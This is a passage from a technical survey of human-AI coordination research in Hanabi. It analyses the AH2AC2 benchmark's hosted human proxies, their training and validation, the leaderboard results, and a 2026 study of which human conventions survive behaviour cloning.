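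Agents' scores with the clone also influenced which ones were tested with people. Hu and colleagues left out Off-Belief Learning and similar methods because those agents score around 16 with a comparable clone, while the two they tested score around 23, so they considered the comparison unfair. One of the two had trained with that clone and the other with its descendant. Overcooked proxies ranked agents wrongly in this situation, and nobody knows how an Off-Belief agent would have done with the same 56 testers. Other groups could not easily find out even with simulated partners because, as Dizdarević and colleagues note, the datasets and proxies from this period remained closed. Dizdarević and colleagues later built a hosted benchmark partly for this reason.

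## The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge: hosted proxies built from 147,621 Hanabi games

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2) is a benchmark by Dizdarević and colleagues. In ad hoc play, an agent meets partners it has never practised with, which may have been trained by a quite different method. The partners here are four human proxies, two for two-player Hanabi and two for three-player. The researchers trained them on 147,621 games from hanab.live, 101,096 with two players and 46,525 with three. They released 3,079 of the games and kept the proxies on a server. A candidate agent plays through an interface that shows it only what a player at the table would see.

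The released dataset is deliberately small, to encourage methods that need little human data. For two players, the researchers set aside 858 games for validation and another 858 for testing, then released the validation games and 1,000 of the games used to train the proxies. The three-player release has 221 validation games and 1,000 others. The test games remain secret because agents must predict the human moves in them in an optional second part of the challenge.

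To take part, a research group registers its experiment in advance and receives a private key. The key allows one run of 1,000 games for each number of players, and the result goes on a public leaderboard. The AH2AC2 documentation also describes a second key, which gives unlimited practice with partners that move at random. This lets a group check that its software works, but not how well its agent would play with the proxies.

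### What the secrecy protects and what it hides

Hosting the proxies prevents research groups from tuning their agents to them, which is possible with the public Overcooked clones. Each group gets one attempt and cannot train on the proxies, and registering the experiment would make a bad result hard to hide.

Because the proxies are hosted, outsiders have to take them largely on trust. They cannot plot the proxies' games against human ones, as Yu and colleagues did for Overcooked, look for a hint that people understand and the proxies don't, or have a person play with a proxy. The only proxy games a group can study in quantity are those its own agent played.

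The data is also hard to inspect. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* points out that the released games carry no player identifiers, so outsiders cannot tell whether a few very active players supplied most of them. A group also cannot build a good substitute for the proxies from the released games. A clone fitted to 1,000 of them scored 2.12 points when paired with the hosted proxies.

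Keeping the proxies private is sensible for a leaderboard, but it makes it hard for researchers to check how closely the proxies match human play, as they normally would before using them as a scientific measure. The hosts could do much of this checking themselves, or run outsiders' tests on request, without releasing the proxies.

### From clone to proxy

Each proxy began as a recurrent clone with two or three layers of 512 memory units. The researchers tried many combinations of network size and training settings and kept the best two for each number of players. As in the earlier Hanabi work, they shuffled the colours during training. After every pass through the data, the clone played 5,000 games with copies of itself, always taking its most likely action. The researchers kept the version with the highest average score, as Hu and colleagues had done for Clone Bot.

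They then improved each clone by reinforcement learning. The method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected, but limits how far one update can move the policy. The researchers used the independent version, in which every player learns from its own view of the game and treats the others as part of the environment. Each proxy started with the clone's weights and played with its own copies for five billion timesteps. Training minimised

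L(θ) = (1 − λ) · L_PPO(θ) + λ · KL( π_clone ‖ π_θ )

where π_θ is the proxy and L_PPO falls as it learns to score more. The second term is the penalty for moving away from the clone:

KL( π_clone ‖ π_θ ) = Σ π_clone(a | h) log[ π_clone(a | h) / π_θ(a | h) ]

Here λ divides the weight between scoring and imitation. It lies between 0 and 1, unlike the λ in piKL, which is measured in points. The two-player proxies used 0.3 and 0.2, and the three-player proxies 0.1 and 0.15.

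The order of the two policies in the penalty matters. Suppose the clone gives one hint 90% of the time and another 10%, and the new policy cuts the second hint to 0.1%. The penalty above is then 0.37, but it would be 0.10 with the order reversed, as in piKL. As the second hint's probability approaches zero, the penalty above grows without limit, while the piKL version stays below 0.11. In principle, this training therefore protects less common human habits better than piKL does, but the protection applies in the test games only if the proxy samples its actions from its policy.

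### The gain is mostly fewer lost games

The table compares each clone with the proxy developed from it, over 5,000 games of self-play. A team that loses all three lives scores 0. The last column is the average score in the remaining games, calculated from the other figures.

| Proxy | Average score, clone → proxy | Games scoring 0 | Average of the other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, λ = 0.3 | 19.6 → 22.6 | 11.4% → 0.10% | 22.1 → 22.6 |
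| Two players, λ = 0.2 | 19.0 → 23.0 | 17.7% → 0.04% | 23.0 → 23.0 |
| Three players, λ = 0.1 | 5.2 → 20.9 | 75.8% → 0.34% | 21.4 → 21.0 |
| Three players, λ = 0.15 | 7.3 → 21.2 | 66.0% → 0.20% | 21.5 → 21.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised the three-player scores by about 14 to 16 points, mainly by removing fatal mistakes. The last column hardly changes because the clones already scored about as well as the finished proxies in games where they avoided losing all their lives. This comparison slightly overstates the clones' skill if the games they survived were the easier ones.

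The human games average 23.09 points with two players and 22.94 with three. The two-player proxies score within about half a point of the human average, and the three-player proxies score about two points below it.

The proxies predicted human moves less accurately than the clones did. On the secret test games, average action-prediction accuracy was 67% for the two-player clones and 63% for the proxies; with three players, it fell from 51% to 44%. Cross-entropy loss rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with two players and from 0.54 to 0.62 with three. Because several moves are often reasonable in Hanabi, the researchers also measured how often the human move was among the proxy's top choices. With two players, it was in the top two 82% of the time and in the top four 95% of the time.

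The proxies therefore still rank moves much as people do. As with any clone, however, this check covers only positions from games people played with each other.

### Testing human-likeness without humans

Besides testing prediction, Dizdarević and colleagues paired the proxies with the original clones. The clones generally did much better with a proxy than with their own copies. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 points with its copies and 18.92 with two proxies. These mixed teams should have failed if reinforcement learning had replaced the human conventions with private ones.

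A stronger partner would raise the score somewhat anyway, so the comparison needs a control. The researchers trained another agent from the same clone with identical settings but no penalty. It averaged 3.99 points with its own copies and 6.93 with two proxies. But that agent had become very weak, so it is unclear how much of its failure with the proxies came from incompatible conventions.

A separate experiment with two players gives a cleaner answer. The researchers trained eight agents from a new clone, varying only λ.

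| λ | Accuracy on human test games | Perfect games (of 5,000) | Games scoring 0 (of 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 60.5% | 1,599 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 1,564 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 66.3% | 1,280 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |
| Clone alone | 67.4% | – | – |

The agents with λ at 0 or 0.01 never lost a game with their own copies, and their average scores were well above the clone's 19.53. But when they played with the clone, the team scored lower than two clones did. They had become good players with the wrong conventions. This shows that an agent can fail the cross-play and prediction checks, so the checks would have caught one that had drifted a long way from human play.

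The checks are much weaker at detecting small departures from human play. Every proxy descends from a clone, so if the clone never learned a convention, the proxy will lack it too, and the two will still play well together. The experiment also covered only two-player games. The three-player proxies used a lighter penalty of 0.1 and lost more accuracy, and there is no comparable series to show whether that penalty was enough.

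As a check that doesn't depend on the clones, the researchers compared 50,000 proxy self-play games with the human games on two measures of style from Canaan and colleagues. Information per play measures how much a player knows from hints about each card it plays, from 0 (neither colour nor rank) to 1 (both). Communicativeness, as before, measures how readily a player gives hints.

| | Information per play | Communicativeness |
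|---|---|---|
| People, two players | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Two-player proxies | 0.43 and 0.44 | 0.45 and 0.48 |
| People, three players | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Three-player proxies | 0.44 and 0.44 | 0.47 and 0.46 |

Dizdarević and colleagues take the close match as a sign of similar behaviour and strategy, but two averages are weak evidence for that. If half the players had an information score of 0.30 and the other half 0.58, a proxy that always scored 0.44 would match their average exactly without resembling any of them.

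Some of the agreement on communicativeness also follows from the rules. In a two-player game, 40 cards remain in the deck after the deal, and each play or discard draws one. A team that empties the deck must make 40 plays and discards, whatever its style. The human games last about 66 turns, which leaves roughly 25 for hints. Any team that scores well and uses its hint tokens freely will give about that many. The measure would be more convincing if agents known to play unlike people scored differently on it, but the comparison includes none.

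The researchers also reviewed each move of one two-player game between proxies and judged that 88% of the 66 moves followed the community's conventions. In three of the eight failures, a player should have played the same blue 3 but didn't. The researchers thought most of the mistakes came from applying the wrong convention, as a person might. This is the only check that accounts for what hints mean, and it covers a single game, with no human game judged the same way for comparison.

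None of these checks involved a live human partner. Dizdarević and colleagues say "the ultimate validation" requires one and leave it to future work. They suggest comparing people's scores when they play with the proxies and with other people. Nobody seems to have run this test since. The closest later study, by Fukushima and Puphal, measured human games and newly trained clones but not the hosted proxies.

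An even more useful test for a benchmark would pair several candidate agents with both proxies and people and compare the rankings. Proxies that score well with people on average could still rank the agents wrongly, because a proxy's error can vary between agents, as it did in Overcooked.

### The first leaderboard

Dizdarević and colleagues ran nine baseline agents for the first leaderboard. The table is ordered by two-player score. Lower cross-entropy means better prediction of human moves.

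| Candidate agent | Human data | Two players: average | Median | Cross-entropy | Three players: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 | – |
| Best response to the small-data clone | 1,000 games | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 | 12.87 |
| Human-regularised training | 1,000 games | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 | 14.03 |
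| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given conventions | written rules | 9.91 | 0 | – | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 5.43 | 0 | – | 14.38 |
| Small-data clone | 1,000 games | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 | 3.31 |

In two-player games, the proxies themselves average 22.76, and a best response to a policy cloned from all the training games averages 22.59 when paired with them. These scores are reference points for what is possible with the whole dataset.

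Off-Belief Learning ranked first without training on any human games. It beat the best response even though the best response had an advantage, since its clone was trained on games from the same pool as the proxies. As in Overcooked, this makes the result more credible than a win for the best response would have been.

Off-Belief Learning also scored highest with Clone Bot, which was trained on games from Board Game Arena, followed by Other-Play, with self-play last. The gap between the top two was similar (8.2 points with Clone Bot and 7.1 here). The two evaluations didn't use all the same agents, and proxies trained on data from different sites can share faults, but at least this ranking doesn't depend on one community's games.

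Part of the explanation may be that Off-Belief Learning arrives at some human conventions without human data. Fukushima and Puphal found that at higher levels the agents increasingly treat a colour hint as a signal to play the card at once, which is also the most common convention among hanab.live players.

The small-data results are less conclusive than the ranking suggests. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot make good use of a small set of human games, but the baselines differ in more than their data. The best response used a simple network with no memory, although hints in Hanabi often matter several turns later. The researchers also trained three versions of it and entered the one with the lowest cross-entropy on the validation games, but the table shows that cross-entropy is a poor guide to how well an agent plays with the proxies. A better network and a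 better way of choosing among versions might close some of the 1.6-point gap.

Each candidate played 1,000 games, so luck with the cards explains little of the larger differences. Even if half of an agent's games scored 0 and the rest about 20, the standard error of its mean score would be only 0.3 points. Luck in training could still affect the differences, because the self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents each come from a single training run.

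Fictitious Co-Play did far worse than its Overcooked results would suggest. Its training pool contained 144 partners, four saved versions of each of 36 self-play agents, compared with 96 in the original study. In Overcooked, a varied pool covers many of the ways a person might move around the kitchen. But in Hanabi, each self-play agent may develop its own private code for hints, and learning all 36 codes doesn't teach an agent what people mean by a hint.

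### Predicting people and working with them

The small-data clone predicts human moves better than any other candidate but has the lowest score. The best response to that clone has the second-highest score but predicts human moves worse than every agent except the self-play agent. With three players, it predicts them worst of all. Across the seven two-player agents with both results, the rank correlation between prediction quality and score is about −0.2, so there is no sign that better predictors score higher.

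The clone fails because a few mistakes can reduce a Hanabi score to zero. It takes about 33 turns per game. If it scored around 20 in the games it survived, its average of 2.12 means it lost about 89% of all its games. To lose that many through its own errors, it would have to misplay a card on about 15% of its turns, assuming the errors are independent. Its most likely action differs from the human one in 54% of decisions, so fewer than a third of these differences would have to be failed plays. The others could be harmless, such as equally good alternative hints, but accuracy counts them the same as fatal plays.

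Cross-entropy has the opposite problem with the best response. Reinforcement learning for score tends to produce a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one action. If a person chose a different action, the loss is very large, even if the agent's choice was just as good. The best response's preferred move matched the human one in only 25% of two-player decisions, yet it averaged 19.41 points. To cooperate, it had to give hints that the proxies understood and act sensibly on theirs, but it didn't have to choose the same moves as a person in the same seat.

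Human-regularised training falls between the two. Starting from the small-data clone, it raised the score from 2.12 to 12.76 and increased the cross-entropy only from 0.86 to 0.96. The same method produced the hosted proxies, which score ten points more because their clones were trained on around a hundred times as many games. A weak clone was apparently good enough as a training partner for the best response but not as the starting point for a proxy.

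The split between prediction and cooperation also limits what the proxies' own accuracy can establish. A proxy has to choose the moves that people choose, because the candidate must interpret them, and it has to react to the candidate's moves as people would. Accuracy on human games measures the first ability directly but tests the second only with human partners. Unusual reactions to an unusual partner would hardly affect the 63% accuracy, but they could determine which candidate ranks first.

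### Language models in Hanabi

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, was the only language model on the first leaderboard. It received the rules and the current position as text, with no training on the game. A second version of the prompt added the basic hanab.live conventions.

With those conventions, the model averaged 9.91 points in two-player games, but its median was 0. It therefore lost all three lives to failed plays in at least half of its games, which pulled down its average. In the rest, it coordinated well and must have averaged around 20 points or more, close to the average of Off-Belief Learning.

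DeepSeek-R1 has the highest three-player scores in the table, but it played only 100 games. The standard error is probably close to a point, so its 0.6-point lead over human-regularised training means little. The three-player rules text printed in the paper swaps two numbers, giving the team three hint tokens and eight lives, although it says elsewhere that the third lost life ends the game. If the tests used this text, the model may have taken more risks than it should have.

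Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in teams of two to five copies of the same model. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 with two players and a simple prompt. This is much higher than 5.43, but the model was playing with a copy of itself, and teams kept their points after losing all their lives. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. Reasoning models such as o3 and Grok-3-mini did better when the prompt listed what each card could still be and asked for probabilities, while most models without extended reasoning did worse with that prompt.

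In the same study, teams that mixed two models scored between what each model scored with copies of itself. Agents trained by self-play usually do far worse than that with unfamiliar partners. Language models may interpret hints similarly because they all learned from human writing, some of it presumably about Hanabi. Hayler and colleagues found that language models often risk using a private code, but some of the games they used were built to have two equally good conventions. One was a toy version of Hanabi whose payoffs they changed because the original had only one best joint strategy. The full game may have enough natural readings for language models to avoid many clashes between conventions.

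Ramesh and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much stronger in general. Neither those results nor the DeepSeek-R1 scores show how well a current model would play with the hosted proxies. This is worth testing because the proxies' conventions are published on the web. A language model can read them, or may have learned them in training, whereas Off-Belief Learning had to reach any convention by itself.

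### Whose play the proxies represent

According to Dizdarević and colleagues, all the games follow the H-Group conventions, the system taught on hanab.live. The conventions cover which card a hint refers to when it applies to several, which card to discard next, and how to warn a partner not to discard a valuable card. Players who haven't learned them would be unlikely to guess the meaning of a finesse, in which a player hints to one teammate about a card that cannot be played yet to signal that another teammate should play an unhinted card first.

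The challenge score therefore estimates how well an agent would do with people who know the H-Group system. It could be a poor estimate of how well the agent would do with beginners or players from another site. An agent that learned the system perfectly might rank high on the leaderboard and still do badly with beginners, as human experts did in the Board Game Arena experiment.

Dizdarević and colleagues reply that the conventions are a collection of techniques rather than a single strategy. They say players learn these techniques gradually and combine them differently depending on their skill, so the data contains many styles. They add that the proxies have memory and can respond when a partner uses a different convention.

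This is a fair answer to the criticism that the data is uniform, but a weaker defense of the proxies. There are only two proxies for each number of players, both fitted to everyone's games, with no input for a player's strength or habits. The two differ in network size, training settings and λ, but they imitate the same people. The researchers note with approval that the proxies play well with one another and seem to have settled on compatible strategies. This limits coverage, because the second proxy then tests little that the first doesn't. Memory helps only to the extent that the records show people coping with partners who break the conventions.

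The records probably contain few such games, because the collection seems to leave out games in which a team lost all its lives. The lowest score among the 101,096 two-player games is 1, and it is very unlikely that none of those teams ever lost. The released two-player games have no score below 13. Fukushima and Puphal treat this as a selection rule, but 13 may just be the lowest score in a small sample, since very low scores are rare when lost games are excluded.

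Their own collection of 425 two-player games from the same site has an average score of 18.52, compared with about 23.4 for the released games. In 87 of the 425, the score was below 13. If all 87 were lost games worth 0, the other 338 would average 23.3, close to the released games. The absence of lost games from the release could therefore explain nearly the whole difference, and perhaps a fifth of real games on the site are lost. The sample includes only 95 pairs of players, so the true share could be quite different.

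The two-player clones lost 11% and 18% of their games, and reinforcement learning cut this to a tenth of a percent or less. If people on the site lose close to a fifth of their games, the clones' loss rates were more human than those of the finished proxies. The clones may have lost for different reasons than people do, and a test partner that loses games at random would be a nuisance. But a candidate that plays with the proxies almost never has to save a game after its partner blunders, as it often would with people.

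Rare conventions raise a similar concern. A finesse comes up in only a small share of plays, so a proxy could ignore it and still do well on every check that Dizdarević and colleagues made. Researchers can measure whether clones keep such conventions, at least with clones of their own.

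## Which human conventions survive cloning: a 2026 test in Hanabi

Testing whether a clone has kept a convention requires a way to detect conventions in game records. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) proposes a method based on risk. Players who understand each other can safely play cards that would look reckless to someone who took every hint literally. The convention gap measures how much less often the players' cards fail than that literal reader would expect.

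### Comparing plays with a literal reading

For each card that someone plays, a program computes p̂, the probability that the play fails, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. The outcome y is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded. Over N plays, the gap is

gap = (1/N) Σ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

and is expressed in percentage points.

In an example from Fukushima and colleagues, hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack at 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would be playable. The player counts the copies not visible in the stacks, the discards or the partner's hand.

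| Possible card | Unseen copies | Would it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | yes |
| Red 3, red 4, red 5 | 1 each | no |
| Blue 2 | 1 | no |
| Blue 3 | 0 | no |
| Blue 4 | 2 | yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | no |

Three of the eight unseen copies fit, so the chance that the play fails is p̂ = 5/8, or 62.5%. If people made many plays like this and only 10% failed, the gap between the predicted and actual failure rates would be 52.5 points.

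This player has no hints about the other cards in the hand, which keeps the count simple. Players usually do have such hints, and a hint about one card can change the odds for another. For instance, if the player knows that a different card is the last unseen red 2, this one cannot be a red 2. The program therefore calculates the odds over every possible hand. Treating each card separately would raise the gap for human pairs by two points.

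Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what has been said and seen, and the partner's choices reveal nothing about the hidden cards beyond their literal result. Every arrangement of the unseen cards that fits the record is then equally likely, so p̂ is the true chance of failure. In simulations built to meet these conditions, the gap over two million plays was −0.01 points.

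If the gap stays away from zero, at least one condition fails. If the shuffle was fair and the players had no outside information, the partner's choices must have conveyed extra information. The hanab.live records can't fully rule out outside information, such as chat or how long a partner took to move.

A positive gap doesn't prove that the players share a convention. If one player tends to hint playable cards and the other always plays the card just hinted, the gap will be positive even if neither knows the other's rule. In one such simulation it reached 15.5 points. A larger gap doesn't mean better play either. The level-5 Off-Belief Learning agent is one level above the agent that led the challenge's two-player leaderboard. It averages 24.16 points per game with copies of itself, compared with 18.52 for human pairs, but the human pairs have the larger gap.

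A gap of zero is just as ambiguous. An agent that plays only cards it knows to be safe has p̂ = 0 on every play, so its gap is zero no matter how informative its partner is. Positive and negative gaps in different situations can also cancel out.

### People fail more often with some partners

The table compares the 425 hanab.live games discussed earlier with games between people and AI agents, and with simulated games between AI agents.

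| Players | Plays | Predicted failure | Actual failure | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners (people's plays only) | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| AI agents with AI agents | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The human pairs weren't just choosing the literally safest cards. On the same turns, the card with the lowest p̂ in the player's hand would have failed 15.6% of the time. The figure for AI pairs is weak evidence about AI in general, because it comes from seven simple rule-based agents and 82% of their plays were certain to succeed. Off-Belief Learning agents have gaps from +1.6 points at level 1 to +21.7 at level 5 when they play with copies of themselves.

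The games between people and AI come from a 2017 study by Eger, Martens and Alfaro Cordoba. A program randomly assigned one of three agents to each game. The Outer agent gives hints that add information. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular action. Full does the same and treats the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

| AI partner | Predicted failure of people's plays | Actual failure | Gap (points) | Hinted cards that were playable |
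|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 57.4% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 59.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 43.5% |

People took about the same literal risk with all three agents but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. All 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap between literal risk and failure rate with Full, so the difference isn't due to better players happening to get better partners. Two of the 228 participants made over half of the plays, but leaving them out hardly changes the difference between Full and Outer.

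This is a problem for a proxy fitted only to games between people, which learns to act on hints because doing so usually works with human partners. With a candidate that hints like Outer, the clone will probably keep acting on hints and lose lives. People did much the same on average (the literal risk of their plays barely changed), so the clone could predict them correctly for a while. But games between people provide little evidence of whether, or how soon, players become more careful with such a partner.

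It also means that a proxy doesn't have to fail as rarely as people do with each other. A proxy that failed on 5% of its plays with Outer would match the human pairs but poorly imitate a person playing with Outer.

The partner matters even more for cards that have received no hints. When human pairs played such cards, the predicted failure rate was 68.5% and the actual rate was 22.3%. When people played them with AI partners, the predicted rate was 72.2% and the actual rate was 84.3%. The actual rate was probably higher with AI partners because a partner who hints playable cards leaves the unplayable ones unhinted, so an unhinted card is more likely to fail than a literal count suggests.

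### How a hint can point to a different card

Experienced players sometimes have a good reason to play an unhinted card. According to H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, a hint to play a card also promises that the team holds any cards that must be played before it. In the finesse, no hinted card can be the missing one, so a player looks for it among the unhinted cards, starting from the left.

In the three-player example in H-Group's *The Finesse*, the red stack is at 2 and Alice hints red to Cathy, marking a red 4. Bob plays next. He can see that the 4 can't be played yet, and nobody has a hinted card that could be the red 3. He concludes that his own leftmost unhinted card must be the red 3 and plays it without having seen it. Cathy then plays the 4, so a single hint gets two cards played.

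The cloning test used two-player games, in which the same player holds both the hinted card and the card that must be played before it. An example adapted from H-Group's *Level 2 Challenge Questions* starts with every stack at 1 and no discards. Alice hints "3", which touches one card in the middle of Bob's hand, his only hinted card. No 3 is playable yet. The card isn't Bob's next discard, so Alice isn't telling him to save it. Bob sees three 1s and two 4s in her hand, but no 2. If Alice's hint is sound, he must hold the 2 that makes his 3 playable. He plays his leftmost unhinted card, finds that it is the 2, and can play the 3 on his next turn.

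A literal reader would advise against playing this card. Bob hasn't seen 40 of the cards. Ten are 3s, which he can rule out because the hint didn't touch this card. Of the other 30, only the ten 2s would be playable, so p̂, the estimated chance that the play fails, is 2/3. In the hanab.live games, Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases where someone played an unhinted card straight after a colour hint to another card. The average p̂ was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of the plays failed.

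Not every such play is a finesse. *Intro to Referential Sieve* describes a system that a player called timotree invented in 2021, in which a colour hint normally means "play the card to the left of this one". In an advanced H-Group move, a colour hint about a card whose rank is already known makes the partner play a different card.

Other convention systems may explain why these plays are so much more common in one collection than in the other. Counting both colour and rank hints, people in the 425 hanab.live games played an unhinted card after a hint to another card 286 times, or about twice in every three games. In the 1,752 games analysed from the challenge's release, this happened 229 times, or about once in every eight games. Fukushima and Puphal consider such differences consistent with the release's lack of lost games. But only 87 of the hanab.live games scored below 13, and those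 87 would have to contain nearly three of these plays each to explain the whole difference. A few pairs using something like Referential Sieve could account for some of it.

### Two clones and a fixed partner

Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the challenge's released two-player games and held out the other 158. They also trained a control clone on games that the level-5 Off-Belief agent had played with copies of itself. The two clones had the same network, settings and amount of data, so a loss that affected only the human clone would have to come from something in the human games.

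They registered four predictions before training:

- The control would keep the level-5 agent's conventions, including its response to colour hints.
- The human clone would keep the response to colour hints, but lose plays prompted by a hint to another card and plays of unhinted cards.
- Clones trained on more games would keep more.
- The human clone would play worse with its own copy than the control would.

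Neither clone could play coherently with a copy of itself. The human clone scored 0 in every game, and the control scored 0 in 97.2% of games. The researchers therefore paired each clone with the level-5 agent for 500 games and measured only the clone's plays.

All figures in the table except the shares are gaps in percentage points. The clone learned from the challenge's games, not from the hanab.live logs in the second column.

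| Situation | People, hanab.live logs | People, challenge games | Share of plays, challenge games | Human clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest card, played right after a colour hint to it | about +52 | – | 31.5% (cards in any position) | +59.9 |
| After a colour hint to another card | +61.3 | +48.9 | 1.1% | −5.7 |
| After a rank hint to another card | +41.1 | +39.9 | 0.8% | −8.1 |
| Unhinted newest card | +48.8 | +37.2 | 1.1% | −32.0 |
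| Unhinted older card | +43.2 | +35.3 | 0.7% | −17.6 |

The clone kept the most common convention, that a colour hint means "play this card". In the other four situations it did no better than a player who reads hints literally, and with unhinted cards it did clearly worse. It rarely played an unhinted newest card, but 95.5% of those plays failed.

Fukushima and Puphal compare the clone with the hanab.live logs, which makes the losses look somewhat larger than they are. Compared with the games it was trained on, the clone's gap still fell sharply, from +48.9 to −5.7 after a colour hint to another card and from +37.2 to −32.0 on unhinted newest cards. All four predictions came true, though the last did so only nominally, because both clones played very badly with copies of themselves.

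### Are rare conventions lost because they are rare?

Fukushima and Puphal argue that what the clone loses depends on how often a situation appears in its data, not on how large the human gap is. This is plausible because, at the rates in the released games, 1,700 games would contain about 13,000 plays made right after a colour hint to the card, but only about 220 plays of an unhinted card after a hint to another card (0.2% of all decisions).

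Errors on these 220 decisions add little to the average loss, so training does little to correct them. Suppose a good model would give the human move a probability of 80% in each decision, but the clone gives it 5%. The average cross-entropy loss rises by only 0.002 × ln(0.80/0.05), or about 0.006, where 0.002 is these decisions' share of the total. The clones behind the challenge's two-player proxies had an average loss of 0.48, so an error of this size would be easy to miss.

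The control provides the best evidence that rarity explains the loss. The level-5 agent seldom plays an unhinted newest card (0.8% of its plays), and when it does, its gap is +23.5. The control's gap in the same situation was only +2.6 (95% interval −11.2 to +16.7). Clashing conventions can't easily explain this difference, because the control was playing with the agent it had learned from.

The control's overall pattern of gaps still correlated at r = 0.929 with that of the level-5 agent. Fukushima and Puphal take this as evidence that the human clone's losses aren't a general effect of having little data. That is reasonable for common situations. But the control also lost most of the gap in this rare one, which suggests that rare conventions are hard to clone whether humans or agents use them, and that human conventions may not be especially hard to clone.

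However, rarity probably doesn't explain all of the human clone's losses. The human figures come from games in which a partner could hint one card to mean "play another". The level-5 agent hardly ever makes plays that depend on such hints, and presumably seldom intends its own hints that way. A clone that had learned the finesse perfectly could still look bad with this partner, because it would sometimes play an unhinted card in response to a hint that wasn't meant as a signal to play it.

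Two other results suggest that the partner matters. Real people also had a negative gap on unhinted cards when they played with AI agents, although those were different people and different agents. The clone's gap after colour hints was also larger than people's, more likely because the level-5 agent gives very reliable colour hints than because the clone understood them better than people do. The −5.7 and −32.0 therefore probably reflect both lost conventions and a partner that doesn't share them. The control can't separate the two effects because it had no such mismatch with its partner.

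An earlier experiment avoids the mismatch by putting clones in every seat. Hu, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination*, used a three-player clone built like Clone Bot, the Board Game Arena clone. In 1,000 games they found 1,376 positions where a finesse was possible. They forced the first two players to make the right moves, and the third player then correctly played the hinted card in 1,183 of them (86%). Three agents trained without human data did so in only 32% to 43% of theirs.

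On their own, copies of the clone carried out a finesse in only one of those 1,183 positions. They could do the easy part, playing a hinted card, but they almost never set up the finesse and made the blind play. If the clone was trained on the usual three-player data, it had more than 100,000 games to learn from, so a large dataset doesn't guarantee that a clone will use the convention. But Hu and colleagues don't report how often the recorded players would have tried a finesse in such positions. Many people on Board Game Arena may not know the move, in which case the clone was imitating them correctly.

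### Would more games help?

Fukushima and Puphal trained more control clones on larger sets of AI games and compared each clone's pattern of gaps with the level-5 agent's.

| Training games | Correlation with the level-5 agent |
|---|---|
| 1,858 | 0.842 |
| 5,000 | 0.916 |
| 20,000 | 0.967 |

With 20,000 games, the control's total gap was +21.2, almost the same as the original agent's +21.7. Given enough examples, cloning can evidently preserve most of a player's conventions.

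The improvement may be partly due to clones surviving longer. The smallest control seems to have been measured in games with a copy of itself, and it lost nearly all of them. A control trained on about as much data already reached 0.929 when its partner was the level-5 agent. A correlation across all situations can also be high even if the clone still gets a few rare situations wrong.

People are harder to clone than this agent, which always makes the same choice after the same history. If most people in the records don't recognise a finesse, a clone that always takes its most likely action will miss it too, however many games it is trained on. Nobody has published a comparable series for human clones, and the 1,858 released two-player games are too few to produce one.

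### What the hosted proxies may have kept

Fukushima and Puphal did not measure the challenge's hosted proxies. The two-player proxies started from clones trained on about sixty times as many games as the small human clone. If the released games are typical, their training set contains around 13,000 plays of an unhinted card after a hint to another card. The small clone learned the colour-hint convention from about as many examples. The finesse requires a more complicated inference, so that many may not be enough, but the hosted proxies had a much better chance of learning it than the small clone did. Reinforcement learning could then have strengthened or weakened the habit.

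The published checks could not show which happened. A proxy that got all of these plays wrong would lose only about 0.2 percentage points of action-prediction accuracy. Replacing them with ordinary plays would change average information per play by about 0.002, too little to show after rounding. Self-play scores would not help much either. When Fukushima and Puphal prevented the level-5 agent from making the type of play that contributed most to its gap, its team scored only 0.39 points less per game, partly because the agent often played the same cards a little later.

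A convention missing from the proxy could still affect how candidates rank. If a candidate uses a finesse and the proxy treats the hint as an ordinary instruction to play the hinted card, the play fails and the team loses a life. An experienced person would have understood the hint. A candidate that can't recognise a finesse isn't penalised if the proxy never gives one. This would favour agents such as Off-Belief Learning, whose level-5 version seldom makes the blind play that a finesse calls for.

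A direct test would use positions from human games in which someone played an unhinted card after a hint to another card. Researchers could count how often the proxy's most likely action is to play the same card, and how often it makes such a play when the person did not. The proxy wouldn't need a partner, so mismatched conventions couldn't distort the result. The 158 games that Fukushima and Puphal held out probably contain only about 20 such plays. The challenge's 858 secret two-player test games should contain about 110, enough to estimate the proxy's success rate with a standard error of about five percentage points. Dizdarević and colleagues could run the test without releasing the games or the proxies.

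## Chess: proxies fitted by skill level and to single players

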